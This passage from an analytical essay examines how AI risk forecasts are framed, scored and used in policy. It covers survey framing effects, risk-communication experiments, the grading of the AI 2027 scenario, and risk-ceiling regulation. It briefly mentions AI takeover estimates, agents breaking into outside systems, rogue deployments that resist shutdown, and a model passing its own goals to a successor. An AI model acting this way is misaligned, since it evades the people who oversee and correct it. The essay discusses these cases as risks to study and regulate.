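Human forecasters have a similar difficulty. Metaculus says that all 297 questions in its spring tournament were due to resolve between January and May. On questions like these, a forecaster can look up how often similar things have happened, follow the news and soon learn from mistakes. Someone who has learned this way to tell a 60 percent chance from a 70 percent one may be no better than anyone else at telling 0.02 percent from 0.2 percent, the kind of difference that matters for AI catastrophe. Good Judgment similarly complains that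 ForecastBench's questions are not about emerging risks or problems with sparse data.

Short-range forecasters would be more useful on the earlier steps. They could estimate the chance that another company's agents break into an outside system by March, or that METR's next assessment finds rogue deployments harder to shut down. These questions resolve soon enough for the forecasters to build a track record. Someone would still have to guess how often a failed safeguard leads to catastrophe.

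## How the two framings affect experts and the public

Experts give different answers about AGI depending on whether a survey asks for a date or a probability. The best evidence comes from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues), which in October 2023 surveyed 2,778 AI researchers who had recently published at a leading AI conference or in a leading journal.

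### Asking experts for a year or a probability

Grace and colleagues asked when "high-level machine intelligence" would be feasible, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Half of the respondents, chosen at random, gave the probability that it would be feasible within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. The other half gave the number of years until that probability would reach 10, 50 and 90 percent. The researchers fitted a curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves, which gave a date for each half.

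Respondents who named years put the 50 percent point in 2040, 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities put it in 2057, 34 years away. The 2016 and 2022 surveys had found a gap in the same direction, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. If the hazard is constant, these medians imply annual risks of arrival of 4.0 percent and 2.0 percent respectively, so the question format alone would change the annual risk by a factor of two.

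One possible reason is that people avoid giving high probabilities. Someone may hesitate to call AGI 90 percent likely within fifty years, but if asked for the year by which it is 90 percent likely, they have to name a year. The format probably matters less to someone like Kokotajlo, who forecasts for a living, than to the respondents, only 7.6 percent of whom said they had thought extensively about when smarter-than-human AI would arrive.

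An older survey asked only for dates. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, report the answers of 170 people, out of 549 they invited in 2012 and 2013. The median respondent gave high-level machine intelligence a 10 percent chance by 2022, 50 percent by 2040 and 90 percent by 2075. In 2023, Grace and colleagues' combined date for a 50 percent chance was 2047, so it looks as though experts had become more cautious over the decade. But the half of the 2023 sample who named years, as Müller and Bostrom's respondents had, also arrived at 2040. They did so for a harder milestone, since Müller and Bostrom required only that AI do most professions as well as a typical human. (The two surveys also averaged the answers differently.)

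A question about dates is hard to answer for people who think AGI may never arrive. Müller and Bostrom let respondents answer "never", and 16.5 percent did when asked for the year by which AGI would be 90 percent likely. The averages leave these people out, which makes the group seem more confident that AGI will arrive than it was. If the question had asked for probabilities, they could have given low ones.

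The wording of the milestone mattered even more than the format. Grace and colleagues asked other respondents when machines would be able to do every occupation, rather than every task, better and more cheaply than people. The 50 percent date was 2116, nearly seventy years later than the date for tasks, even though occupations presumably consist of tasks. The researchers can't explain the gap. The questions also differed in other ways, as respondents asked about occupations had first considered four particular jobs, including truck driver and surgeon.

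Limiting the time allowed for a catastrophe had a much smaller effect. When asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, 47 percent of respondents put the chance above 10 percent. AI Impacts, which ran the survey, asked some people about only the next 100 years, and 41 percent of them put the chance above 10 percent. Perhaps most respondents expect any catastrophe to come within that time. They may also have paid little attention to the time limit, in which case a question about a single year might produce answers that are far too high.

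Wording can change the public's estimates much more. Grace and colleagues cite research from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on the question. People who saw example odds for some unlikely events gave much lower estimates. A yearly risk from an opinion poll would therefore mean very little unless the pollster published the exact question.

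By January 2026, the AI Impacts blog had published a reanalysis of the 2023 survey but no newer survey. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers a panel survey from April and May 2026, in which panelists gave dates for some questions and values by a fixed date for others. To measure the effect of the format, the institute would have to split the panel randomly and, on the same question, ask one half for a date and the other half for a value by a fixed date.

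None of these experiments compared a date with a hazard rate. Both halves of Grace and colleagues' sample described the cumulative probability that a capability arrives, and nobody gave the risk for each year separately.

### How dangerous the risk seems

People often disregard very small probabilities, which makes it hard to warn them with a yearly figure. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, in *Accident Probabilities and Seat Belt Usage*, describe a game in which players could insure an imaginary farm against five hazards. The rarer hazards did more damage, so the average loss from each was the same. Of the players, 73 percent insured against a small loss with a 25 percent chance, but only 33 percent insured against a 0.2 percent chance of losing the whole farm. The experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel put the yearly risk of an AI catastrophe under rapid progress at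 a similar level, about 0.2 percent.

The same yearly risk gives a larger number when it is stated over a longer period. A 1 percent yearly risk of flooding, for example, is a 26 percent risk over 30 years. *The Role of the Affect and Availability Heuristics in Risk Communication* (Keller, Siegrist and Gutscher, 2006) reports two studies in which people saw more danger in a flood risk given for a longer period, such as 30 years, than for one year. People's own experience of flooding also affected how they interpreted the information. In a third study, participants who had seen photographs of flooded houses perceived more risk than a control group did. There are no photographs of an AI catastrophe, so forecasters may have to rely more on the numbers, or on a story like AI 2027.

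Describing a danger over a shorter period can also make it seem greater. Chandran and Menon (2004), in *When a Day Means More than a Year*, had 46 undergraduates read about mononucleosis, a viral infection spread by kissing. One version described what happens "every day" and the other what happens "every year", and neither gave figures. On a scale from 0 to 100, students in the "every day" group rated their own risk at 22 on average, compared with 5 in the "every year" group. In a second study, 64 students read about radiation from cell phones, and the averages were 68 for "every day" and 26 for "every year".

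These differences are enormous for a change of one word, but they may have arisen because the students were given no figures. They read that a "significant number" of people were affected, and a significant number every day could be far more than a significant number every year. Bonner and Newell (2008), in *How to make a risk seem riskier*, gave 48 students figures for eleven causes of death and asked them to rate the risk of each from 0 to 25. In one week the students read, for example, that cancer kills 100 Australians every day, and in another week that it kills 36,500 every year. They now rated the risks higher in the yearly version, at an average of 14.5 against 13.2 in the daily one. People seem to react to the size of the number and make too little allowance for the period it covers.

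However, 18 of the 48 students gave the daily version higher ratings. Bonner and Newell's result is still the better guide to how people would react to a stated risk, because forecasters nearly always give a number. The AI Futures Project's proposed limit of 1 percent a month equals about 11 percent a year. If people respond to percentages as these students did to deaths, the monthly limit will sound much safer than the yearly one, though both permit the same risk.

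### How near the risk seems

A danger can seem nearer without seeming more likely, so researchers need to ask about the two separately. Chandran and Menon did this in a third study, in which 153 undergraduates read about heart disease. Some read about what happens "every day" or "every year", and others about what would happen "tomorrow" or "a year from now". The "every day" and "tomorrow" wordings made the disease seem closer in time and easier to picture, and they also raised the students' estimates of their own lifetime risk. Those estimates were 56 for "every day" and 42 for "every year", and 48 for "tomorrow" and 37 for "a year from now".

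The effect reversed when the message was about people who avoid heart disease rather than people who succumb to it. Students who read how many people avoid the disease every day put their own risk at 34, compared with 42 for those who read how many avoid it every year. A shorter period therefore seems to strengthen the message, whether the news is good or bad. An AI company that reported how many attacks its safeguards stop every day might make people feel safer, even if the same figures would have worried them in a report about attempted attacks.

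How a forecaster expresses a date may matter too. In *When ‘year’ feels near*, Sirwani, Sokolova and Shu combined whiskey auction data with seven experiments and found that a period feels longer when people describe it as a length, such as "10 years", than when they name the calendar year. If so, "AGI by 2030" should sound closer than "AGI in about four years".

Research on patience points the same way. People are more willing to wait for a larger reward when they are told the date it will arrive than when they are told the number of days. One explanation is that a date makes the wait feel shorter. *Nailing down the perceptual explanation of the Date/Delay Effect in temporal discounting* (Bröder and Krauß, 2026) points out that the few studies supporting this explanation relied on rating scales with methodological weaknesses. All of this research concerns purchases and rewards, which people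 usually expect to receive, whereas a reader may not believe that AGI will arrive by 2030, however near the date feels.

### What people say they will do, and what they do

Slovic and colleagues tested whether the way crash risk is presented affects how often people expect to wear a seat belt. They estimated that about one car trip in 3.5 million ended in a fatal accident, and one in 100,000 in a disabling injury. The average American's 800 trips a year add up to 40,000 over fifty years of driving, which carries about a 33 percent chance of at least one disabling injury and about a 1 percent chance of a fatal accident. The researchers gave the single-trip figures to one group and the lifetime figures to another, 79 people in all, most of them students. In the single-trip group, 10 percent thought the information would change how often they wore a seat belt, while 39 percent of the lifetime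 group expected to wear one more.

The groups were given different conclusions as well as different numbers. People who saw the single-trip figures also read that seat belts were "just not necessary", while those who saw the lifetime figures read that wearing one was "quite important". Nobody can tell how much of the gap between the groups came from the longer period and how much from being told what to conclude. The researchers doubted that the effect would last through many more safe trips.

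In a larger follow-up, *Development and Test of a Motivational Approach and Materials*, Schwalm and Slovic (1982) checked whether people actually wore their seat belts. They assigned 285 people at random to eight groups. Five groups saw or heard announcements warning that one in three people would suffer a serious injury over a lifetime of driving. Two saw films without that statistic, one about seat belts and the other about drunk drivers, and the last group received no message. Those who got the lifetime warning on both television and radio reported the largest increase in wearing seat belts. But the drunk-driving film, which didn't mention seat belts, raised reported use more than either radio version of the lifetime warning.

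The researchers also observed seat-belt use, which rose dramatically during the study. They could not attribute the rise to any particular message, and suspected that the experiment itself and their method of observation had affected it. The lifetime warning may have changed behavior, but this study can't show that it did. This uncertainty is a good reason to be cautious about experiments that only ask people what they intend to do.

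Chandran and Menon also measured only intentions. In the heart disease study, students who read that people succumb to the disease "every day" were more willing to take precautions, such as seeing a doctor or exercising, than those who read "every year" (averaging 4.5 versus 3.7 on a seven-point scale). In the cell phone study, students who read "every year" were keener to learn more and sign up for a newsletter if the recommended precautions were easy, but how easy they were made no difference to students who read "every day". Members of the public can do very little about AI risk on their own, so a warning that relies on a yearly figure might work better if it gave them something easy to do.

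### Support for policies

In the seat-belt experiment, 78 percent of people who saw the lifetime figures favored a law requiring seat belts or air bags, compared with 54 percent of those who saw the single-trip figures. The extra statements may have affected these answers as well.

The closest experiment on AI varied the date and found no effect on policy support. The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang surveyed 2,440 American adults in March 2024, according to ScienceBlog. They told three groups that "transformative AI" would cause job losses, giving the date as 2026, 2030 or 2060, and gave a control group no forecast. UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) reports that earlier dates generally did not make people more concerned about losing jobs, and did not increase support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining. Together, the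 three forecasts raised concern compared with the control group but did not change policy preferences.

UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* adds that the dates made no meaningful difference to when respondents expected job losses. This makes the null result harder to interpret, because most respondents apparently didn't believe that AI would take jobs by 2026. If they had believed it and still not wanted the government to act, that would show that a nearer danger doesn't change their politics. Any effect on worry was small. The university's article says people who read the earlier dates were slightly more anxious about losing their jobs, while the study's abstract reports that earlier dates generally did not raise concern.

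The experiment could also have missed a small effect. If the four groups were equal, each had about 610 people. With groups of that size, researchers have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 8 percentage points in a yes-or-no answer when opinion is evenly split, but they would often miss a difference of 3 or 4 points. Menon and Zhang note that their result fits a wider body of research in which making people feel closer to a risk does not necessarily make them support policies against it.

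Job losses are also very different from extinction. People may think they can find another job, or may oppose a basic income for reasons unrelated to AI. And respondents in March 2024 had not seen AI agents break into another company's computers. The experiment is decent evidence that putting an earlier year in a headline won't by itself win support for policies on automation, but we can't infer much from it about how people would respond to a warning that AI might kill them.

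Researchers could measure people's actions as well as their opinions. Boffa, Levi and colleagues (2026) ran a survey experiment on AI and jobs with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, and recorded which policies they favored and who signed petitions on Change.org. Signing a petition takes little effort, but researchers can check whether someone did it.

### The missing experiment

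No published experiment appears to have compared one group's reactions to a predicted date for an AI catastrophe with another group's reactions to the equivalent yearly risk. Menon and Zhang varied the date, so their groups received different forecasts. The flood and seat-belt experiments varied the time period used to express a risk, but none gave a predicted date.

A proper test would use one event and one forecast, because if the groups read about different events, the experiment might only show that people fear extinction more than automation. Suppose the event is an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity, and the forecast is a constant risk of 2 percent a year from January 2027. One group would read that the risk is 2 percent in 2027, another that the catastrophe is as likely as not to have happened by 2061, and a third that it has an 18 percent chance of happening by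 the end of 2036. A control group would read no forecast. Every group that got a forecast would also read that the risk stays the same each year as long as no catastrophe has happened. Without that sentence, people who saw only the 2061 date couldn't work out the risk for 2027, so the groups would differ in the information they had as well as in how it was framed.

The researchers would also have to repeat the test with a forecast in which the yearly risk changes. At a constant 2 percent a year, "2061" might reassure people who would worry about "2 percent this year". With the rising forecast that has a five-year median, "an even chance within five years" would probably sound far worse than "0.6 percent in the first year". Which framing alarms people more may therefore depend on the forecast, and testing only one could easily lead to the wrong general rule.

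Participants would then estimate the chance of a catastrophe within one year and within ten, say how near it felt, and answer questions about particular laws. They could also sign a real petition or donate part of their payment. Under the constant forecast, the correct estimates are 2 and 18 percent, so the researchers could see which version people understood best and which frightened them most. A framing that made people put the yearly risk at 40 percent would be a bad way to inform them, even if it led many of them to sign the petition.

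Each of the four groups would need about 1,570 people, or roughly 6,300 in total, for the study to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 5-point difference in support for a law. Boffa and colleagues recruited almost twice that many. The researchers could survey the same people again a year later, when the effect of the wording might have worn off and some participants might have lost trust in a forecast that had not yet come true.

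## Judging forecasters when nothing has happened yet

People who stop trusting a forecast after one quiet year are usually overreacting. Alexander's arithmetic for Ukraine starts with a listener who thinks a forecaster is as likely to be right as a skeptic who rules the event out. If the forecaster put that year's risk at 1 percent, a quiet year lowers the forecaster's chance of being right only from 50 percent to 49.7 percent. The chance drops to 33 percent if the event hasn't happened by the forecaster's median date, and to 9 percent if it hasn't happened by the date by which the forecaster was 90 percent sure it would.

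The 90 percent date is therefore the one to ask forecasters for, though it may be far off. At the end of 2025, Lifland's 90 percent date for Automated Coder was 2085.

A good forecaster should expect about half of the events they forecast not to happen by their median dates. One such miss has a 50% chance of happening, while twenty in a row on unrelated events would have about a one-in-a-million chance. If twenty forecasters all miss the same median date for AGI, though, they may have made a single shared mistake, because they had much the same evidence.

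### Scoring a quiet year

Forecasters usually compare records with one of two scoring rules, and a lower score is better on both. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The logarithmic score is −ln(p), where p is the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened.

| Forecast for the year | Brier, no event | Brier, event | Logarithmic, no event | Logarithmic, event |
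|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0001 | 0.98 | 0.010 | 4.61 |
| 10% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.105 | 2.30 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.693 | 0.693 |

After a quiet year, the 1 percent forecaster has the best score on both rules. But the true risk could still have been 10 percent, since nine out of ten years at that risk are quiet. In that case, the 10 percent forecaster would do better in the long run, with an average logarithmic score of 0.33 against 0.47 (lower is better). Both rules are "proper", meaning that forecasters get their best expected score by stating what they believe.

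That average includes the years in which the event happens, but after human extinction nobody would be left to work out the scores. In every year that anyone can score, a forecast of zero gets a perfect score, so the rules would reward forecasters for saying zero whatever they believed. Someone who gave extinction a 90 percent chance and was right would never get credit. This problem doesn't arise for the arrival of AGI, or for a disaster that kills a million people, because people would be left to check the forecasts.

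The logarithmic score can also compare dates with rates. If a forecaster gives a risk for each year, the penalties for quiet years add up to the cumulative hazard. If nothing has happened by the forecaster's median date, the total penalty is 0.693, however they spread the risk over the years. By the 90 percent date, it is 2.30. A forecaster who says 1 percent every year takes 69 quiet years to reach 0.693.

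Scoring forecasts each year also removes the benefit of postponing a predicted date. A forecaster who assumes a constant hazard and says "five years" every year gets a penalty of 0.139 a year. After five years the total is 0.693, the same as if they had kept their original date.

### Who cried wolf?

Anyone who accuses a forecaster of crying wolf should name the forecaster, the predicted event and a date that has passed. Many critics of people who warn about AI don't do this. Neither the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause nor that year's one-sentence statement on extinction gave a date for a catastrophe. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, predicted in 2023 that AI would be smarter than people within 5 to 20 years, which means 2028 at the earliest. Critics also cite GPT-2, which OpenAI held back in 2019 because it was worried about misuse such as fake news. OpenAI didn't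 claim that the model might end the world.

The accusation became popular in Washington after GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, disappointed many users. David Sacks, who was advising the White House on AI, wrote in a post that the "Doomer narratives were wrong" (reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct*, 2025). He said that doomers had expected the leading model to improve itself, leave its rivals behind and quickly become superintelligent. Instead, the top models had similar scores and kept overtaking one another. Sacks did not name a forecaster or a date, and he added that the situation could change.

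Sacks's criticism was most obviously aimed at AI 2027, but that scenario's takeoff to superintelligence happens during 2027, so the prediction wasn't due for over a year. He did have a point about the race between AI companies. In the scenario, the leading company is three to nine months ahead of its rivals in late 2025, while the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) puts the real lead among American companies at no more than two months.

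Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, went further and called the notion of imminent AGI "effectively proven wrong". In *Yes AI continues to make rapid progress*, Mowshowitz (2025) thinks this is reasonable if "imminent" means within about a year, but not if it means a few years. Hardly anyone's median forecast had been 2025 or earlier. Mowshowitz compares Krishnan to someone who heard in 1906 that a great-power war was becoming more likely, and announced in 1911 that the danger had passed. Krishnan's claim was as hard to check as a vague warning, because he didn't say what he meant by "imminent".

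The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote in The New York Times that the "fever dream" of imminent superintelligence was breaking and that AGI by 2027 now seemed remote. Mowshowitz reports that Marcus's own estimate was 8 to 15 years, which few readers would have guessed from the article. Transformer's *GPT-5’s botched launch has serious consequences* raised the concern that policymakers would think AI was slowing down and feel less urgency about preparing for it.

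Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a dated prediction that failed. In March 2025 he said that AI would be writing 90 percent of code within three to six months. Six months later, Mowshowitz estimated that AI was writing about 40 percent of all code, and 20 to 25 percent of the code that people put to use. This failure is a fair reason to give less weight to Anthropic's other dates, even though the prediction wasn't about catastrophe. One of those dates falls this month. In August 2025, Anthropic's Jack Clark thought that "powerful AI" was on track to be "buildable" by the end of 2026. A system can be buildable without anyone having built it, so it may still be unclear at the end of the year whether he was right.

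President Trump criticized AI warnings by citing a deadline from climate change. On September 21, 2026, he wrote that people who had once said "We'll all be dead in twelve years" because of global warming were now saying that AI would kill everyone, according to Raw Story's *Trump scoffs at AI apocalypse warnings and vows to hit the gas* (2026). He didn't name them. The twelve years probably come from a 2018 report by the UN's climate panel, which found that limiting warming to 1.5°C would require deep cuts in emissions by 2030. Some politicians and journalists turned this into a countdown to the end of the world, which the panel had not predicted. That countdown doesn't end until about 2030. AI forecasters couldn't have avoided this accusation by being more careful, because it rests on a claim about the climate.

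A warning can also look false because people acted on it. Programmers spent years fixing the Y2K bug, which could have made computers misread the year 2000, and when little went wrong, many people decided it had just been a panic. An AI forecaster can guard against this by stating what the risk would be if nobody took new precautions, but once people take them, a year without a disaster no longer tests the forecast.

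### Forecasts that moved both ways

Many forecasters, including Kokotajlo and Lifland, moved their dates later during 2025, then earlier again in 2026. If they were only raising false alarms, their dates would keep moving later. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin (2026) recalls that in October 2025 the programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" and thought they would take another decade to work. Two months later, after trying newer agents, Karpathy said he had never felt so far behind as a programmer. Wiblin had been preparing a video about why experts expected AGI later, and says it may be the worst-timed thing he has ever published. By July 2026, his own forecast had moved about a year earlier.

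Opinion changed much more than the measured rate of progress did. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines about 40 benchmarks, has risen two to three times as fast since September 2024 as before, and it kept rising through the gloomy autumn of 2025. By November 2026, *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) reported that experts thought superintelligence might arrive as soon as 2027. Anyone judging the forecasters by the prevailing mood would have called them alarmists in autumn 2025 and perhaps too cautious a year later.

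### Grading AI 2027

The AI Futures Project first graded its own scenario in February 2026. For each numerical prediction, it calculated how fast the world was moving compared with the scenario, so that 1 meant on pace and 0.5 meant half as fast. The combined result was about 0.65, though some predictions did much better than others.

| Prediction | AI 2027 | Actual result |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, by mid 2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
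| Leading company's annualized revenue, late 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion (OpenAI) |
| Leading company's valuation reaches $500 billion | June 2025 | By October 2025 (OpenAI) |

The coding score had started at 72 percent, so it rose by only 2.5 of the expected 13 points.

The overall grade depends on how one averages. Averaging all fifteen predictions individually gives 75 percent, and their median is 84 percent. The group published a lower figure, averaged by category so that the seven predictions about computing power wouldn't dominate. For coding time horizons, it gave two grades. Progress was 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of its model that matched the scenario, but only 0.66 times as fast as on the graph it had originally shared, which contained an error. The 0.66 is the fairer grade, since readers saw that graph.

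One of the lowest grades was 17 percent, for how much AI speeds up software research. In a comment on the blog Second Thoughts, a member of the group said the grade was low mostly because the group had lowered its estimate of the speed-up at the start of the scenario.

In August the AI Futures Project raised the overall figure to between 70 and 90 percent, but it had also dropped some old predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores. Dropping them makes sense for measuring AI's current pace. A grade for the original forecast should still include them, because SWE-bench was one of its clearest misses.

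At 65 percent of the scenario's pace, the takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid 2029. The group expected it later, from mid 2028 to mid 2030, because growth in computing power and staff was likely to slow. It also thought that even at the end of 2026, nobody could be very confident about whether the takeoff would begin in 2027. The part of AI 2027 that frightens people most, in which AIs turn on humanity, can't be graded yet because its predicted date hasn't arrived.

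### The earthquake at Parkfield

Earthquake scientists have used both dates and long-run probabilities. Earthquakes of about magnitude 6 struck near Parkfield, a town on California's San Andreas fault, in 1857, 1881, 1901, 1922, 1934 and 1966, about 22 years apart on average. In 1985 William Bakun and Allan Lindh of the US Geological Survey predicted the next one for around 1988, with a 95 percent chance that it would come before 1993, but it didn't come until September 28, 2004.

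1988 passed without the predicted earthquake, which was only weak evidence against Bakun and Lindh. By the time 1993 arrived, their prediction had failed by its own standard, with a logarithmic penalty of 3.0. Their window was too narrow partly because they had treated the 1934 earthquake, which came only 12 years after the one before, as an exception.

The failed prediction was evidence against the theory that earthquakes at Parkfield come at regular intervals. Seismologists had filled the area with instruments to catch the predicted earthquake, so they recorded the 2004 one in unusual detail. Anyone who decided in 1993 that Parkfield was safe was also wrong, since an earthquake did come.

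A steady forecast of 4.5 percent a year would still have seemed reasonable, because at that rate there was about a 40 percent chance of no earthquake between the prediction and September 2004. But people would have learned little from the wait about whether the forecast was right.

Seismologists' best-known public forecasts are now long-run probabilities. The U.S. Geological Survey gives a 72 percent chance of at least one earthquake of magnitude 6.7 or more in the San Francisco Bay Area between 2014 and 2043, or about 4.2 percent a year. This forecast is useful for building codes and insurance but hard to prove wrong, because even if it is right, there is a 65 percent chance of a decade without such an earthquake and a 28 percent chance of thirty years without one. Seismologists can partly address this by testing their methods on smaller earthquakes, which become about ten times as common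 with each one-point drop in magnitude. Nobody knows of a similar rule connecting small AI accidents to large ones.

### What forecasters can do

A full probability distribution is the most useful thing a forecaster can publish, because anyone can then work out the risk for each year and score the forecast. A very wide distribution is hard to prove wrong, though. Ord's 80 percent range for transformative AI runs from 3 to 100 years. That may well be an honest estimate, but almost nothing that happens this decade could be strong evidence against it.

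Forecasters should also define their terms before the results come in. In March 2026 Paul Christiano wrote that the world was "around the 90th percentile" of his 2021 timelines, as Wiblin quotes him. This could mean that his 90 percent date had arrived without transformative AI, which would be a bad miss, or that AI was progressing faster than in 90 percent of the futures he had imagined. The rest of the passage suggests the second meaning, since he then says that transformative AI may be one to four years away. AI 2027 caused similar confusion when newspapers compared its most likely year with later medians.

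Forecasters should also define the conditions under which their forecasts apply. The AI Futures Project's forecasts assume the fastest feasible progress, so the group can reasonably say that they no longer apply if a government slows development. It should therefore say in advance how much of a slowdown would count. Otherwise, it could blame a slowdown whenever the AI it predicted arrives late.

A public log of revisions makes it harder for forecasters to change a predicted date unnoticed. The AI Futures Project has published one for Kokotajlo and Lifland that goes back to 2018 and links to many of their original statements. The investor Jason Calacanis said that Amazon would replace all its factory workers and drivers before 2030. When someone offered to bet against him, he replied that this would happen in 2035 and be well under way by 2030. Mowshowitz points out that these are two very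 different predictions. A log would expose the change, and scoring each year's forecast would also prevent a forecaster from logging every postponement without ever admitting to being wrong.

People notice when a forecaster moves a predicted date, but a forecaster who says "1 percent a year" can repeat it for decades without anyone showing it to be wrong, and can change it to 2 percent with little risk of embarrassment. The best remedy is to also predict earlier events that resolve often. Someone who puts the yearly risk of an AI catastrophe at 1 percent could also give the chance that an AI agent breaks into an outside company next year, and say how the 1 percent would change if that did or didn't happen. If no result would change the estimate, listeners have little reason to take it seriously.

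Several groups already make short-range predictions about AI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyzes a survey of forecasts for that year. Respondents overestimated progress on SWE-bench (88 percent predicted, 81 percent actual) but underestimated the leading companies' combined revenue by about half. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) grades its writer's own predictions five months early. The forecast for coding time horizons looked too low within two months. The writer also thought AI had already disproved a prediction that it couldn't get a paper into a top mathematics journal, but this proved ambiguous on a closer look.

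The State of AI Report, an annual review, has graded 69 of its predictions since 2018 and counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. That 48 percent hit rate would be excellent if the predictions were bold but poor if they were safe, and readers can't easily tell which without a probability for each. *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner that predicted AGI by 2027, has been graded better. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) rates three of the essay's major predictions as on track, one as clearly wrong, two as open and two as too early to grade, and it states in advance what evidence would change each verdict.

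A good record on such questions shows that the forecaster understands how AI is developing, which most people who quote a p(doom) can't demonstrate. For the reasons Narayanan and Kapoor give, it doesn't validate an estimate of the chance of catastrophe.

### Forecasters and developers

A forecaster who puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 2 percent when it is really 0.2 percent has misinformed people and should lose some influence. A developer whose AI creates a 2 percent risk of catastrophe has endangered everyone, even if nothing happens and no forecaster noticed the risk. People judge drunk drivers the same way. A drunk driver who gets home safely has still endangered everyone on the road, and police can arrest him without having predicted a crash.

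Critics who treat a missed date as a reason to leave AI companies alone confuse these two kinds of responsibility. Amodei's mistaken forecast about code is a reason to doubt his next one, but it is not evidence about whether Anthropic's safeguards work.

AI companies also forecast the risks of their own models, and they have a reason to make those forecasts low. A company that underestimates the risk can sell its model while everyone else bears the extra risk, whereas an outside forecaster who makes the same mistake may lose some reputation. Any enforceable limit on developers has to deal with that incentive, and waiting to see whether the company was right would be a poor way to do it.

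## Deadlines and risk ceilings in policy

A legislature that trusts a forecast of when dangerous AI will arrive can set deadlines for agencies to prepare. It might require auditors inside every leading AI company by January 2028, and anyone could then check whether they were there. Such a law would not limit the risk a company may create before 2028, and the deadline would be too late if dangerous AI arrived in 2027.

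Estimates of risk per month or year support different rules. A risk ceiling forbids a company from exceeding a certain probability of catastrophe. A tripwire brings in inspectors or starts a pause when the estimate passes a set level. A government could also charge companies for the risk they create, whether or not anything goes wrong. Ordinary liability can't do this, because courts award damages only after the harm, and a company that had wrecked civilization could not pay. If a catastrophe would do $100 trillion of damage, a company that ran a 0.01 percent risk for a month would owe $10 billion. At 1 percent it would owe $1 trillion, so the charge would amount to a ban.

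### A ceiling of 1 percent a month

The AI Futures Project thinks a risk ceiling is the best way to regulate AI companies but is hard to run well, so its August 2026 proposal starts with simpler rules. The government could pause all improvement of the leading models. It could require companies to spend, say, 70 percent of their computing power on outside customers and 25 percent on safety research that they publish. Or it could ban companies from using an AI in their own research until nine months after it finished training. Auditors could check compliance by looking at what the companies' computers are doing.

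The ceiling would require the weighted average of the outside assessors' estimates of a company's risk over a coming period to stay below the limit. Companies could decide how to comply. One might switch to algorithms ten times less efficient but safer, and another might withdraw a model it caught trying to pass its own goals on to the next model. A fixed share of computing power gives a company no reason to do either.

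The group's example covers the 18 months of full-speed progress between Automated Coder and an AI that beats top experts at virtually every cognitive task. Its assessors estimate a 75 percent chance of an irreversible AI takeover at full speed. They think the ceiling could reduce that to about 40 percent while keeping the US ahead of China. The group says that, with three leading companies, the 40 percent comes to an average of roughly 1 percent per company per month.

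To reproduce that figure, one turns the 40 percent into a cumulative hazard and divides it by the number of company-months, which is 3 × 18 = 54:

−ln(1 − 0.40) / 54 = 0.511 / 54 ≈ 0.95 percent

The same calculation gives 2.6 percent at full speed. But the ceiling would work partly by slowing the companies down. The group thinks the US could slow down by about a year before China caught up, which would stretch the 18 months to 30. Spreading the 0.511 over 90 company-months lowers the limit to 0.57 percent. If the government kept the limit at 1 percent and all three companies reached it every month, the total risk would be 59 percent after 30 months. After 46 months it would be 75 percent, the same as at full speed. A monthly ceiling therefore needs an end date or a second limit on the total risk.

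Nobody considers a risk of 1 percent a month safe. The group based the figure on what the US might achieve by acting alone, and would relax it if China sped up.

The assessors' estimates are the weakest part of the plan. If three assessors with equal weights put a company's monthly risk at 0.3, 0.6 and 3 percent, the average is 1.3 percent, which is over the limit. If the company then persuades the most worried assessor to lower their estimate to 1.5 percent, the average falls to 0.8 percent and the company passes. Forecasters already disagree by a factor of a hundred or more about the risk over the next few years, so whoever appoints the assessors largely decides the result.

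The AI Futures Project says it is difficult to build an institution that can withstand such pressure from companies. It also worries that government officials could use an assessment to punish a company they dislike, or take a bribe to go easy on one, and that nobody could prove the estimate was biased. A rule on computing power would apply to every company equally, and corruption would be easier to catch.

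### Gan's two promises

Gan asks whether a government could keep two promises at once: that the monthly hazard never exceeds a ceiling, and that no stage of AI development comes more than a year later than it would at full speed. Gan calls the second promise a development deadline. It protects the lead over a rival country by limiting how long a government can wait, which makes it almost the opposite of a deadline for having safeguards ready.

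The model treats the frontier as a single lab whose computing power doubles every six months. At full speed, the lab uses half of it to make AI more capable, 5 percent for safety research and 45 percent to serve customers. Better AI speeds up the research, which by the end goes ten times as fast on the same computing power.

Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, S, that makes every later model less dangerous. Gan writes the hazard rate as

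λ = [h(F) + k(F) × Ḟ] × exp(−S)

where F is the AI's capability and Ḟ is the speed at which it rises. The first term in the brackets is the state hazard from having the current model in use, and the second is the step hazard from advancing to a stronger one. Whenever S rises by ln 2, or about 0.69, the hazard halves.

The ceiling in Gan's scenario is 0.0492 a month for three companies together, or about 1.6 percent each. Without any safety research, the last and most capable model would have a state hazard of 2.82 a month. Safety knowledge must therefore cut the hazard about 57-fold, for which S has to reach 4.05. Even with all of the lab's computing power on safety, S grows by only 0.236 a month, so the work takes at least

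4.05 / 0.236 ≈ 17.2 months

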